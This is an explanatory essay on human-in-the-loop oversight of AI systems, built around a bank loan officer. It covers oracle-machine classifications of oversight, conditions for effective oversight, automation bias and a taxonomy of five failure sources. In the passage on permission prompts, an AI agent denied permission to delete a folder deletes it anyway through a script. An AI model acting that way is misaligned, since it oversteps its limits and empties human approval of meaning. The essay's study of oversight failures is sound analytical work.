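# How human-in-the-loop AI systems fail, and why the human cannot always control them

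## Who the human in the loop is and what is expected of them

A human in the loop is a person who takes part in an AI system's decisions while the system is in use. Banks, hospitals, armies and software companies put people in this position, mostly hoping they will notice the system's mistakes and stop them before they do harm.

A bank's loan desk is an ordinary example. A customer applies for a loan and gives their age, income and debts. A model trained on the repayment records of earlier borrowers turns these into a score and recommends approval or refusal. A loan officer opens the file, looks at the recommendation, and clicks "approve" or "refuse". The bank can then truthfully say that a person made the decision. How much the officer's review protects the customer depends on what she knows about the case, how long she has for it, what the buttons actually do, and what happens to her if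 she keeps disagreeing with the model.

The machine, officer, screen and office routine together form the set-up that produces the decision. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) argues that the set-up's success depends on how these parts relate to each other, so neither a good machine nor a good officer is enough alone. It does not count people who work on a system before its release, such as those who label its training data, as humans in the loop. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) treats data labelling as a simple form of human in the loop, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also includes it in its definition. The narrower definition is more useful for asking who could have prevented a bad decision, because a labeller never sees the customer's application and can do nothing about it.

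### In, on, out of and in command of the loop

Chiodo and colleagues list four positions that a person can hold.

| Position | The person's part | At the bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the loop | Takes an active part in the system's operation | No answer goes to the customer until the officer has decided |
| On the loop | Supervises, and intervenes only when necessary | The machine sends out answers; the officer watches and can stop one |
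| Out of the loop | Has no direct part | An online application receives a refusal in seconds, and nobody looks at it |
| In command | Determines how the system works at a high level | The head of lending sets the cut-off score and decides which loans the machine may handle |

The distinction between "in the loop" and "on the loop" causes the most confusion. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, base it on the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution, and on the loop if it produces decisions by default and she can intervene to change them. For example, if an officer who handles applications goes home sick and the applications wait for her, she was in the loop. If decision letters keep going out, she was on it. In software the difference may be a single setting, "send when approved" or "send in an hour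 unless stopped", but it determines whether letters go out when nobody is paying attention.

Baum and Laux point out that an officer who must click "approve" on every file, and does so without judgment, is in the loop but provides no oversight. In their view, a well-prepared supervisor on the loop may protect people better. Authors also disagree about how to classify some cases. Suppose an officer must sign off on every decision the machine makes, but can only release it or hold it back. For Baum and Laux, she is in the loop because nothing happens without her. Chiodo and colleagues would class her with people on the loop because she cannot change what the machine has produced. Under either classification, she is a human in the loop in the broad sense of the term, since she takes part in decisions while the system runs.

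The idea of a human in the loop is older than machine learning. Rahwan traces it to supervisory control, the branch of control engineering that studies how operators monitor an automatic process and give it instructions from time to time. Mitchell and colleagues also trace it to aviation, where a person must prevent unintended harm, and to the debate over autonomous weapons, where a person must authorise consequential acts. The loan officer is expected to do both, usually without training comparable to a pilot's.

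### What the person is there to do

Rahwan gives the human in the loop two functions: to spot and correct the system's misbehaviour, and to be accountable for it. Rahwan illustrates the first with credit scoring. A typing error in the age field makes an adult ineligible for credit, but a person can see from a glance at the applicant's photograph that the age is wrong.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) identify nine roles for the human, several of which have little to do with accuracy. The first is correction, which includes fixing errors, fitting a general rule to an unusual case, and countering bias. A person may also serve as a backstop when the system breaks down, give reasons for a decision, take responsibility for it, or show respect to the person it affects. Other people are in the loop to slow the process down, to keep their jobs, to help customers use the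 system, or to show that the organisation has done something.

Crootof and colleagues illustrate error correction with a case from Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to look for benefit fraud. Without human involvement, MIDAS flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked and, when they did not reply, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 percent of these automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent of the findings in which a human reviewer took part. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap does not measure exactly what the reviewers contributed, but human review was a weak check if almost half of the reviewed findings were still wrong.

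Adding judgment is a different job from catching errors. The bank's model may be right about borrowers in general but wrong about a customer whose income dropped last year because she was on parental leave. Her file contains no errors, but the officer has to recognize that the general pattern does not fit her.

A third reason to involve a person is legitimacy. A person can make decisions seem more legitimate without improving them. Martin and Waldman, whose study Crootof and colleagues cite, found that people regarded a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI took part in it, although the origin of the data mattered far more to them. A bank may therefore want a person at the desk regardless of what that person contributes. Some people are also in the loop mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed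 for a system they had little control over.

Crootof and colleagues show that these purposes require different powers. An officer who corrects errors must be able to change the result. An officer who explains refusals must understand how the machine reached them but does not need the power to change them, and one who is there to absorb blame only needs to be present.

The purposes can also conflict. If the bank holds the officer personally liable for every loan she approves against the model's advice, but never for one she approves in line with it, her safest course is to stop correcting the model. Reading each file slowly and carefully helps accuracy but sacrifices the speed for which the bank bought the model. Crootof and colleagues also observe that professions tend to defend their jobs by arguing that people are needed to correct errors. This hides the possibility that a better model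 would correct more errors than the person does. They advise regulators to state which role they want filled, since nobody can otherwise judge whether the person is filling it.

### Four conditions of effective oversight

For oversight meant to reduce risk, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes more exact requirements. A person oversees a system effectively, it argues, if and only if she meets four conditions. She must have sufficient knowledge of her situation, which the paper calls epistemic access. She must have self-control, meaning that she can decide on any course of action open to her and follow it through. She must have causal power, meaning that her actions make a difference to the system or its effects. And her intentions must fit the role. The loan officer can lack any of these even when she is at her desk and her name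 is on the file.

**Understanding.** The screen shows a score of 540 and the word "refuse". It does not show that the model has treated a customer who recently arrived from abroad as someone with a bad credit history, when she has no credit history in this country. The officer does not object because she has no reason to. Sterz and colleagues require the officer to know enough to recognise the risk and to know which action would avert it, though they do not require perfect knowledge.

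**Self-control.** Late in the afternoon, with sixty files left, the officer knows what a proper review involves but can no longer concentrate on one. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar case, in which someone monitors a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Pressure from superiors can similarly limit her freedom to act. According to *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary of guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor, operators should be able to act independently without fear of repercussions.

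**Power to intervene.** If clicking "override" only forwards the file to a queue that nobody reads, the button gives the officer no power to intervene. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, and give the example of a stop button that does not work. They distinguish it from an option that is real but unattractive. If an override works but requires an hour of paperwork, the officer still has the power to intervene, though she may well be less willing to use it.

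The human in the loop needs **fitting intentions**. A loan officer whose bonus depends on how many loans she closes may approve loans for customers who cannot repay. A prejudiced officer may reject applicants with foreign names despite their good scores. Each understands the system, acts freely and has every power she needs, yet makes the outcome worse than the machine would have alone.

Sterz and colleagues argue that knowledge, self-control and causal power together make a person morally responsible, so they equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this account, a bank officer who could not have known, or could not have acted, is not morally responsible for the bad loan, even if the paperwork names the officer as responsible. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as an illusion of human control, in which people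 have the responsibility to prevent harm but lack the agency to do so.

The conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough in a given setting, so their account is hard to use as a pass-or-fail test. It is more useful as a list of things to look for when someone claims that a person is in control.

An officer can also meet all four conditions on her first morning and then lose some of them by doing the work. Three terms describe how this happens.

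Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. The officer reads "refuse" and gives too little weight to the payslips in the same file that contradict it.

Vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to detect rare events as they keep watching for them. Later in her shift, the officer misses a mistyped age that she would have caught at the start, although she is trying just as hard.

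Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests without reading them after seeing many harmless ones. Mitchell and colleagues describe it among users of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps and keep stopping to ask for permission.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, examines what is left for people to do once engineers have automated whatever they can. Designers regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hard ones. Operators must watch the machine and take over when it fails.

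Taking over requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. Bainbridge notes that an experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and because they acquire this sort of knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must take over suddenly has no time to do this. Because a takeover usually means that something unusual has gone wrong, it calls for more skill than normal operation.

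As an automated system improves, its operator has to take over less often and so gets less practice at doing it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Asking the operator to check that the machine is doing the job well is also ironic, since the company installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task, and asks on what basis the operator can accept or reject the machine's decisions if human judgment was not good enough to make them.

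A loan officer is under less time pressure than a plant operator, because she can usually put a file aside until tomorrow, but the loss of knowledge is a problem at the bank too. Bainbridge worried in 1983 that automated plants were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The same is true of a bank that automated its lending years ago. Its older officers once assessed borrowers without a score, while its new ones have only seen files with a score already on them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the irony now applies to AI agents as well, and cite early evidence that software developers lose touch with the agent-written code they must review.

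### Two questions about any set-up

Knowing that a person is present tells us very little. Chiodo and colleagues sort the possibilities by two questions.

A person's influence in the loop depends on what their answer can change. A loan officer who can only hold back the machine's decision has less influence than one who chooses the outcome herself. An officer who works out the loan's amount, term and security with the machine, step by step, has more influence than either.

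Suppose the loan officer refuses a customer who would have repaid. The model may have misread an irregular income, a quota may have left forty seconds for each file, the screen may have hidden the date of birth, the officer may have been tired, or the bank may have been under outside pressure to cut risky lending. The bank's records would look the same in all five cases, showing only a refusal and the officer's name.

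## Three ways to place a human in a machine's decision

How much a loan officer can influence a decision depends on when the bank's program consults her and what it does with her reply. Chiodo and colleagues describe this using the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. It lets them ask whether a different answer from her could have changed the result, which is a more exact question than whether a person is present.

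### A program that stops to ask

An oracle machine is a program that can pause, write down a question, and continue once an answer replaces the question. Mathematicians call the source of the answer an oracle and don't specify how it works. Alan Turing introduced the idea, and mathematicians use it to compare problems that no program can solve on its own. They suppose that a program can get answers to one such problem, and ask which other problems it could then solve.

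In an AI set-up, the person is the oracle. The developer writes the program, including when it stops to ask a question and what it asks. The person supplies a function f that turns each question into an answer. Chiodo and colleagues argue that the person is included because the developer could not write f. If the bank knew exactly how a good officer judges a customer's explanation for a gap in employment, it could put that judgment into the program and do without the officer.

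The developer does not know the person's answers in advance, so the program is best pictured as a tree that forks wherever the person could reply in different ways. Each path ends in an output. The developer sets the tree in advance, and the person's answers select one path.

A question is a **real query** if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. A question is not a real query if the program never reads the answer, as with a comment box whose contents go straight to an archive. It is also not one if different answers lead to different steps but the same possible outputs. Suppose a program has the officer choose whether to verify income with the employer or the tax office, then refuses everyone who scores below 550 regardless of what the check finds. A customer who scores 540 is refused whichever check the officer chooses. Chiodo and colleagues call this an "all roads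 lead to Rome" scenario.

They add an emergency stop that lets the person halt the machine at any query. The machine then produces no output, and they do not count halting as an output when they decide whether a query is real. Computationally, they treat an officer who intervenes without being asked the same as one who answers a query.

These pieces are enough to define three set-ups.

In **trivial monitoring**, the program may consult the person but never sends her a real query. The machine computes a total function, meaning every application x has a definite output h(x), and it can compute that output without help. The officer can let h(x) through or stop it.

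In **endpoint action**, the machine does its work, puts one real query, and takes the answer as the output. This corresponds to a many-one reduction, which has the formula

g(x) = f(h(x)).

Here x is the customer's application, h is the machine's work in turning it into a file with a score and a summary, f is the officer's judgment of that file, and g is the resulting decision. The name "many-one" means that many applications can lead to the same question. An officer who goes only by the file cannot recover what h leaves out, so if two customers' applications produce identical files, the officer must treat them identically, however different the customers are.

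In **involved interaction**, machine and person exchange several real queries, with no limit fixed in advance. This is a Turing reduction that is not also a many-one reduction. Each question depends on the application and any answers the officer has already given, and the exchange continues until the program has what it needs. An officer might say that a customer's income fell because of parental leave, which leads the program to ask when she returns to work. The date might then lead it to propose a loan with lower payments in the first year, which it would not have reached by asking only "approve or refuse?"

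Computer scientists usually call the many-one reduction the stronger of the two, since it demands a more capable oracle for the same problem. Chiodo and colleagues call the Turing reduction stronger because they hold the person fixed, as a bank must work with the officers it has, and ask how many problems the set-up can solve with her help. The best-known unsolvable problem, whether a given program will ever stop running, shows the difference. If an oracle can tell whether any program runs forever, a machine using a Turing reduction can solve the problem by asking the oracle and reversing its answer. A many-one reduction doesn't allow that last step, so the machine would first have to convert every program into another one that runs forever exactly when the original stops, and no method for doing so exists.

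Chiodo and colleagues therefore favour involved interaction. In principle, it gives the person more influence and more chances to bring in her values and notice mistakes before the final output, provided she uses them. It also requires the machine's intermediate steps to be in a form she can understand, which helps only if she makes use of it. The drawback is that the tree has many more branches, so nobody can easily predict its course, and they later argue that this makes it harder to assign responsibility.

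### The route planner

Chiodo and colleagues illustrate the three set-ups with software that plans a car journey.

Under trivial monitoring, the driver types in a start and a destination, and the planner returns one route, which she can follow or ignore. Under endpoint action, the planner returns several routes, with labels such as "fastest", "most fuel efficient" and "passes fuel stations regularly", and she picks one. Under involved interaction, she types "I want to visit my sibling". The planner asks when she is travelling, when she needs to be there, what she has to bring and whether anyone is coming with her, and it computes between the questions. It may then propose a route, or it may suggest taking the train because traffic is bad, travelling on a day closer to the sibling's birthday, or staying at home because of the weather.

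The planner could not have asked all these questions at the start, because the earlier answers determine which later ones are worth asking. The third version also leaves open whether she will drive there today, while the other two assume she will.

The driver's choice of destination shapes the route, but in the first version of the example she counts as having no influence on the computation, because Chiodo and colleagues treat the destination as part of the input x and not as the answer to a query. If the planner first displayed the question "Where to?", typing the same destination would count as answering a query. The bank example avoids this difficulty because the customer supplies the application and the officer supplies the answers. When one person does both, the classification depends on where the analyst decides the computation begins.

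### Cases that test the definitions

Whether a question is real can depend on the machine's other questions. Chiodo and colleagues imagine a machine that tries to guess a whole number n, knowing only that n is the sum of two unknown whole numbers, m and k. It first asks whether m is even. The answer rules out no value of n, because k could be any whole number, so the question is not real. The machine then asks whether k is even. This question is real, because the two answers together settle whether n is even or odd. If the machine had not asked about m, the answer about k would also have ruled nothing out.

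An auditor therefore cannot identify the real queries by checking each question separately. Counting real queries also understates the person's part. In the example, both of her answers were necessary, but the definition counts only the query that came last.

The boundary between one question and many is not firm, because a fixed series of questions can be turned into a single choice. Suppose the route planner asks the driver twenty fixed yes-or-no questions. The answers can combine in 2^20 (1,048,576) ways, so the planner could instead work out a route for each combination and ask her to choose one from the list. Chiodo and colleagues regard the two designs as computationally equivalent, and place them between endpoint action and full use of involved interaction. But the driver can answer twenty questions in a few minutes, while reading the list at one entry per second would take her twelve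 days. Chiodo and colleagues accept this difference and see it as a reason to study people's limits alongside the computation.

The same case makes "no limit fixed in advance" an awkward criterion for real software, because any chat program with a maximum conversation length has such a limit, even if no user ever reaches it. In practice, it matters more whether later questions depend on earlier answers.

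A program can also mishandle the person's answer. Chiodo and colleagues mention a machine that requests a judgment only a human could give and then ignores it, and a worse one that acts against it. They call both queries real, but by their own definition only the second is. If the program ignores the reply, no output depends on it, so the query is not real, and a set-up with no other query is trivial monitoring, however thoughtful the question looked. If the program inverts the reply, sending a refusal whenever the officer clicks "approve", the output does depend on her answer, so the query is real, though the set-up may still defeat her every time. Once she noticed, she could regain control by clicking the wrong button on purpose, because she had influence all along and lacked only the knowledge to use it.

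A person's answer can also affect the output and still serve no purpose. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of asking the person what 1 + 1 is. The machine could have done the sum itself, so the person adds only a chance of error.

Permission prompts of AI agents are harder to classify. Suppose an agent has to free up space on a company's server and asks an engineer for permission to delete a folder of old records, and she refuses. If the agent then stops, she was a trivial monitor. Many agents will look for another way. If the agent compresses the folder and keeps it, her refusal changed the result, so the query was real. Because nobody fixed the number of prompts in advance, the set-up may even count as involved interaction, although all she does is click "yes" or "no". But if the agent writes a short script that deletes the same folder without asking, her refusal changed only the method.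 The prompt looks the same in each case, so she cannot tell from it whether she is forbidding a result or only one way of reaching it.

For this reason, looking at the screen is not enough to classify a set-up. Chiodo and colleagues point out that to establish an endpoint action, one must show that the machine cannot finish by itself and that it makes a real query on every run. This is harder than showing that a person is present. A bank could start by replaying old applications with the officer's answer changed and checking whether the letter changes. A changed letter would prove that the query was real in that case, but no number of replays would prove it for all cases.

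### Does stopping count as an outcome?

Leaving "no output" off the list of outputs is hard to accept when stopping the machine has effects outside the computer. If an officer halts a mortgage application the day before the sale is due to complete, the buyer may lose the house. If a nurse halts an automated infusion, the patient goes without the drug. A person who can only stop the machine can cause either result, so calling her monitoring trivial seems to understate her power. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge in a note that a gatekeeper at the end of the process may be crucial to safety.

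They still have a good reason for excluding halting. If it counted as an output, every machine with an off switch would make a real query, and the category of trivial monitoring would be empty. The distinction between choosing a result and blocking one would also be lost. That distinction matters because a loan officer who can only stop the machine can prevent a bad loan, but she can't approve a good customer whom the machine wrongly refused. She can only hold back the refusal letter. Similarly, in a hospital, the power to stop the wrong drug does not include the power to order the right one.

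The exclusion makes the classification depend on what happens to a case after someone stops it. At one bank, a file on hold stays untouched until somebody remembers it. At another, the system sends a refusal after thirty days. The officer at the first bank is a trivial monitor. The officer at the second is carrying out an endpoint action, and her query is real, because her "hold" leads to an output. Both officers have the same button and may well have had the same training. Anyone applying the scheme has to follow a stopped case to its end before labelling it, and has to ask whether "no output" is a safe state in that line of work.

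### What a person could change and what she does change

By definition, whether a query is real depends on the answers a person could give. If the file contains a recommendation and the officer always clicks it, f only returns the recommendation, and g(x) is whatever the machine proposed. The bank could remove her without changing a single letter. Formally the set-up is still an endpoint action, because a different answer would have produced a different result, but in practice the decision is automated. Chiodo and colleagues depart from the strict definition when they discuss the European court judgment on the credit-scoring company SCHUFA. They class lenders as trivial monitors because the lenders relied so heavily on SCHUFA's scores.

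A related complaint is that a mathematical function is a poor model of a human, because it suggests someone consistent, truthful and perhaps all-knowing. Chiodo and colleagues reply that they assume none of this. They call f fixed only because the developer has little or no influence on it and must build a system that copes with whatever the person answers. The person may be exhausted, change her mind, learn on the job, or choose her moral principles each morning by flipping a coin. Several people may take turns. If she answers the same question differently in the afternoon, the time of day can be treated as part of the question. They claim that the whole set-up works like an oracle machine, without claiming that people are like oracles.

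*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a paper on an oversight method in which AI systems argue before a judge, represents human inconsistency by modeling human judgment as an oracle whose answers are independent random draws, even when the question is the same. On that assumption, a judge who is right 80 percent of the time would be right about 90 percent of the time by taking the majority answer from three attempts. A loan officer's mistakes are rarely so independent. If the screen hides the customer's date of birth, she will miss the same error on all three readings.

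The reply by Chiodo and colleagues rebuts the charge that they idealise people, but it doesn't address the officer who always agrees with the machine, because "always agree" is also a function. They deal with her separately, by listing automation bias among the ways a set-up can fail. The three set-ups are best understood as upper limits on a person's influence, and we have to look at a person's decisions to find out how much of that influence they use.

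### Measuring the person's contribution

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure for this. It relies on entropy, which is the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a foregone conclusion has an entropy of zero. If Z is the final decision and Y is what the machine recommended, the person's share is

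Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

H(Z) is an observer's uncertainty about the decision before she knows anything about the case. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once she knows the machine's recommendation. Douer and Meyer attribute this remainder to the human. A score of 0 means the recommendation completely determines the decision, and a score of 1 means the decision is independent of it.

Suppose the bank's model recommends approval for 50 applications in every 100 and refusal for the other 50, and that the officer overrides equally many of each kind. The formula then gives these scores:

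| Overrides per 100 files | Officer's share |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 20 | 72% |
| 50 | 100% |
| 100 | 0% |

The bank can compute this from its own log, without knowing which decisions were right. That makes the measure easy to compute, but ignoring correctness also produces some odd scores. The share rises much faster than the number of overrides, so an officer who changes one file in ten scores almost half. An officer who reverses every recommendation scores zero, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict her decision. One who tosses a coin over every file gets the maximum score. An officer who reads each file with care, reaches her own conclusion, and finds that the model was right every time scores zero, the same as one who never reads anything. ResQu measures how much of the officer's decisions cannot be predicted from the machine's output. A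 low score is a reason to look more closely at what she is doing, but it does not by itself prove that she is rubber-stamping.

Douer and Meyer also use the model to work out what the person's share ought to be if she is perfectly rational and knows exactly how good the machine is. Their example is a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who has the last word on every engagement. The operator's share depends mainly on the ratio of the machine's sensitivity, meaning its ability to tell targets from non-targets, to her own. When the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, her share falls below 20 percent, and at more than three times it is close to zero. This holds if the machine and the operator give the same weight to the same mistakes. If their priorities differ widely, a rational operator relies less on the machine, even when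 it is more sensitive than she is. The model also assumes that the system's behaviour does not change over time, and it does not account for how long decisions take.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) studies an operator at a cheese factory in Israel who receives an alert when one of thirty milk containers is empty, then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports that a full container is empty, and flushing it would ruin the milk. The operator can climb up and check first, and operators' unaided judgment is estimated to be 90 percent accurate, so the operator has a real choice about whether to flush.

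The operator has little reason to use it. Out of every 100,000 alerts, about 25 are false. Even when the operator believes that a container is still full, the probability that it is empty is 99.8 percent. A needless check costs 750 shekels in lost production, and flushing a full container costs 5,040. Given these probabilities, checking on a hunch costs about 748 shekels on average and flushing costs about 11. The best policy is to obey every alert, which makes the operator's computed share zero. When Douer and colleagues described a case in which an operator had obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk, the shift supervisor, the quality manager and the chief financial officer all held the operator responsible.

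The officer who always agrees may thus be doing the right thing, but people found it hard to defer to a machine in a laboratory experiment. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had 60 students sort items into defective and intact by the length of a rectangle on a screen, with advice from an automatic classifier. For half of the students, the lengths of defective and intact items overlapped so much that they could judge by eye only about as well as a classifier that is right 69 percent of the time. When these students had advice from a classifier that was right 87 percent of the time, their optimal share was 12 percent, but their actual share averaged 46 percent. They told defective from intact items less well than the classifier would have done alone.

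The participants were students doing a made-up task for small prizes, so they may not behave as loan officers would. Douer and Meyer also found that the measured shares were much closer to the optimum in most of the other pairings. Still, the result is a reason not to use the ResQu score as a target. If a bank demanded a higher share from its loan officers, they could raise it by making worse decisions.

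### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux instead distinguish these roles mainly by whether the process needs a person to produce a decision. They call the human in the loop *constitutive*, like a gate, and the human on the loop *corrective*, like a switch.

They illustrate the difference with a well-known scale of automation levels. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion, then goes ahead. Level six is only one step up the scale, but Baum and Laux see it as a different kind of role for the person. Chiodo and colleagues see no important difference between the two levels. They class both as trivial monitoring, because at each level the person can either let the suggestion through or block it.

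The two classifications can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose the bank sends its letters after an hour unless a supervisor intervenes, and she may rewrite them before then. The process can finish without her, so Baum and Laux place her on the loop. But she can change what the customer receives, so she has a real query under the definitions of Chiodo and colleagues. If we read her silence as the answer "send it as it stands", this is an endpoint action. Four arrangements at the bank show how the two distinctions combine.

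| The officer's position | By influence on the output | By causal role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Must choose the decision before anything goes out | Endpoint action | Constitutive |
| Must release each letter, or hold it | Trivial monitoring | Constitutive |
| May rewrite a letter within the hour | Endpoint action | Corrective |
| May stop a letter within the hour | Trivial monitoring | Corrective |

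The two classifications address different concerns, so neither can replace the other. A customer should ask about the human's influence if she fears that nobody can correct a wrong decision, and about the human's causal role if she fears that a decision will be issued with nobody watching.

Both schemes require analysts to first specify which decision they are classifying. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, reroutes around traffic unless she objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than she could react. She is in the loop for the lane change and on the loop for the route. She has no control over the braking in the moment, though she may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand. The label "human in the loop" therefore fits only the lane change, not the car as a whole.

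Baum and Laux also see value in the supervisor who watches attentively and never intervenes. She makes no causal difference to the letters that go out, and her ResQu score would be zero, but she would have stopped a defective letter if one had come up. They regard this readiness as a large part of effective oversight, though no log of past decisions can show whether she had it.

The weapon system's default action can matter a great deal. Douer and Meyer compare a version that fires at a target only if the operator authorises it with one that fires unless the operator aborts. Both give the operator the same information and the same choice, so they receive the same score, and Douer and Meyer conclude that the difference between them is not always as substantial as people think. But their calculation assumes that the operator always decides. If the operator has looked away, the second version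 fires and the first does not.

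## Five places where human oversight can fail

If the operator of that weapon looks away, preventing a repeat requires knowing why. She may have been bored, or the software may have raised no warning. Chiodo and colleagues sort such explanations by where the failure begins, using five categories: the machine components, the process and workflow, the human-machine interface, the human, and exogenous circumstances, meaning conditions outside the set-up. They believe that these categories capture most failures, but they give only a selection of examples under each.

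### What belongs where

A failure of the **machine components** is a fault in the software, such as a biased model, an invented fact, or a type of input the developers didn't plan for. Unfalsifiable outputs also belong here, and they are harder to spot because nobody can show that they are wrong. If the bank's model rates a customer as "somewhat unsettled", the officer has no payslip to check that against. The nearest category is the interface, and the two failures can look the same to the officer. When a score of 540 appears without a reason, the fault is in the machine if the model cannot produce one, and in the interface if the model produces one but the screen leaves it out. The bank needs a different model in the first case, but only a different screen in the second.

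**Process and workflow** covers who does what, in which order, and with how much time and authority. A warning that reaches the officer after the letter has gone out is a process failure, and so is an unrealistic expectation of reviewers. Chiodo and colleagues cite work by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach on a hiring algorithm, which suggests that many people cannot detect systematic bias in its output. An employer who relies on such reviewers to catch that bias has given them a job they cannot do. Process failures can overlap with outside circumstances. A quota that leaves forty seconds for each file is a process failure if the head of lending chose it. If the bank set the quota because a new law requires an answer within a day, part of the cause is outside the bank, although it could still hire more officers.

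Oversight can fail at the **human-machine interface** when information gets lost or garbled between the machine and the person. Causes include badly designed screens, displays that keep changing, poor documentation, insufficient training and bad handovers between people. Showing more information does not always help. In a study by Tsai and colleagues, cited by Chiodo and colleagues, AI assistance with a checking task substantially increased people's mental load because it showed them more content. A bad handover can be a failure of the interface or of the workflow. Say a bank's morning officer holds a file because she suspects fraud, and the afternoon officer releases it. The interface is at fault if the program has no field for a note, but the workflow is at fault if the field exists and the bank never told anyone to use it.

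The **human** category covers failures of the person's own judgment, attention or will. These include automation bias and a lack of courage, as when an officer sees an error but does not want to contradict the model. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a more selective bias, in which people follow an algorithm's advice when it matches stereotypes they already hold. A reviewer with this bias will approve some of the errors she is there to catch. Tiredness can fall under either human or process failure, because Chiodo and colleagues list fatigue as the former and lack of rest as the latter. An officer who misses a mistyped age at the end of a double shift fits both, so we ask where the failure began. In this case it began with the roster, though it would have begun with the officer if she had been out all night before an ordinary shift.

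**Exogenous circumstances** include unreasonable laws, political pressure, conflicting requirements and sudden shocks. They can be hard to distinguish from faults in the machine. When a pandemic closes every restaurant in a city, a lending model trained on earlier borrowers will keep scoring waiters as safe borrowers. The shock comes from outside, but a developer could have built the model to flag applications unlike those in its training data.

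### Why "human error" is not a category

The list came from conversations with start-ups. Between 2020 and 2022, one of the paper's authors served on the ethics advisory board of an accelerator for young AI companies, gave ethics consultations to more than 25 of them, and ran intensive workshops with three other companies. The participants, many trained in computer science, mathematics or engineering, understood in depth how their technology could fail, but their understanding of what could go wrong outside the technology itself was less consistent.

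Those other problems fell into four groups, which became the remaining categories. They concerned working practices, such as giving each client a separate encryption key in case somebody lost one; the colour and lettering of warning messages; users who uploaded sensitive files to poorly secured storage; and contracts that divided liability between a software company and its business customers. Chiodo and colleagues then compared these problems with the research literature and found many of the same failures there under different headings.

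More than once, the adviser heard developers dismiss a problem as human error, and therefore not their responsibility. The label covers very different causes. A bank officer might click the wrong one of two identical buttons, make a mistake because they have only forty seconds per file, or take a bribe. To prevent these errors, the bank would have to change the screen, the quota and the staff respectively. Chiodo and colleagues argue that poor design choices had set people up to fail. They also noticed that developers who disclaimed responsibility for human error often placed great hope in human oversight.

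*It is time to talk about people*, an article on healthcare, describes a similar distinction in the psychologist James Reason's work on safety. A person approach blames the individual closest to the error, while a system approach looks for everything that contributed to it. Reason compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

Blaming the individual remains popular partly because it is cheap. *In Defence of the Human Factor*, an article on cybersecurity, draws on research by Hollnagel and Amalberti, who found that investigators tend to settle on causes that an organisation can correct at an acceptable cost. Dismissing an employee costs much less than repairing a patchy computer network. When two men got firearms past an AI scanner at a Melbourne stadium, early accounts likewise suggested human error as a possible cause. Hollnagel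 calls human error a meaningless concept, but Chiodo and colleagues keep a category for the human and object only to using it for everything that is not software.

The consultations are a narrow basis for a general taxonomy, because they show what developers at young companies foresaw or overlooked, not what goes wrong in hospitals or armies once a system is running. Chiodo and colleagues call their division into five pragmatic, chosen to suit the people who design and run these systems, and accept that a philosopher might divide the field differently.

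### Which set-up invites which failure

All five kinds of failure can occur in trivial monitoring, endpoint action and involved interaction, but each set-up has its own weak points. Chiodo and colleagues argue for the table entries in plain type, and the entries in italics extend their reasoning.

| Where the failure begins | Trivial monitoring | Endpoint action | Involved interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
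| Machine components | Faults pass unchecked because the person lacks the means or mandate to look closely | *Faults in the machine's preparatory work reach the person as settled facts* | The machine may adapt to its user in unintended ways, though she has more chances to notice |
| Process and workflow | The organisation expects real oversight from someone with little power | The request for a decision comes late or leaves too little time | Nobody has settled who does what |
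| Human-machine interface | *The person sees a finished result and nothing of how it came about* | A confusing or incomplete file spoils the one judgment she makes | A confusing display causes trouble at every exchange |
| Human | *Attention fades because she rarely has anything to do* | A bias can decide the case, with no later check | Fatigue and small biases build up, and many exchanges can hide shallow engagement |
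| Exogenous circumstances | *The public credits her with control that she lacks* | *Outside pressure needs to sway only one decision* | *Conflicting requirements pull successive answers in different directions* |

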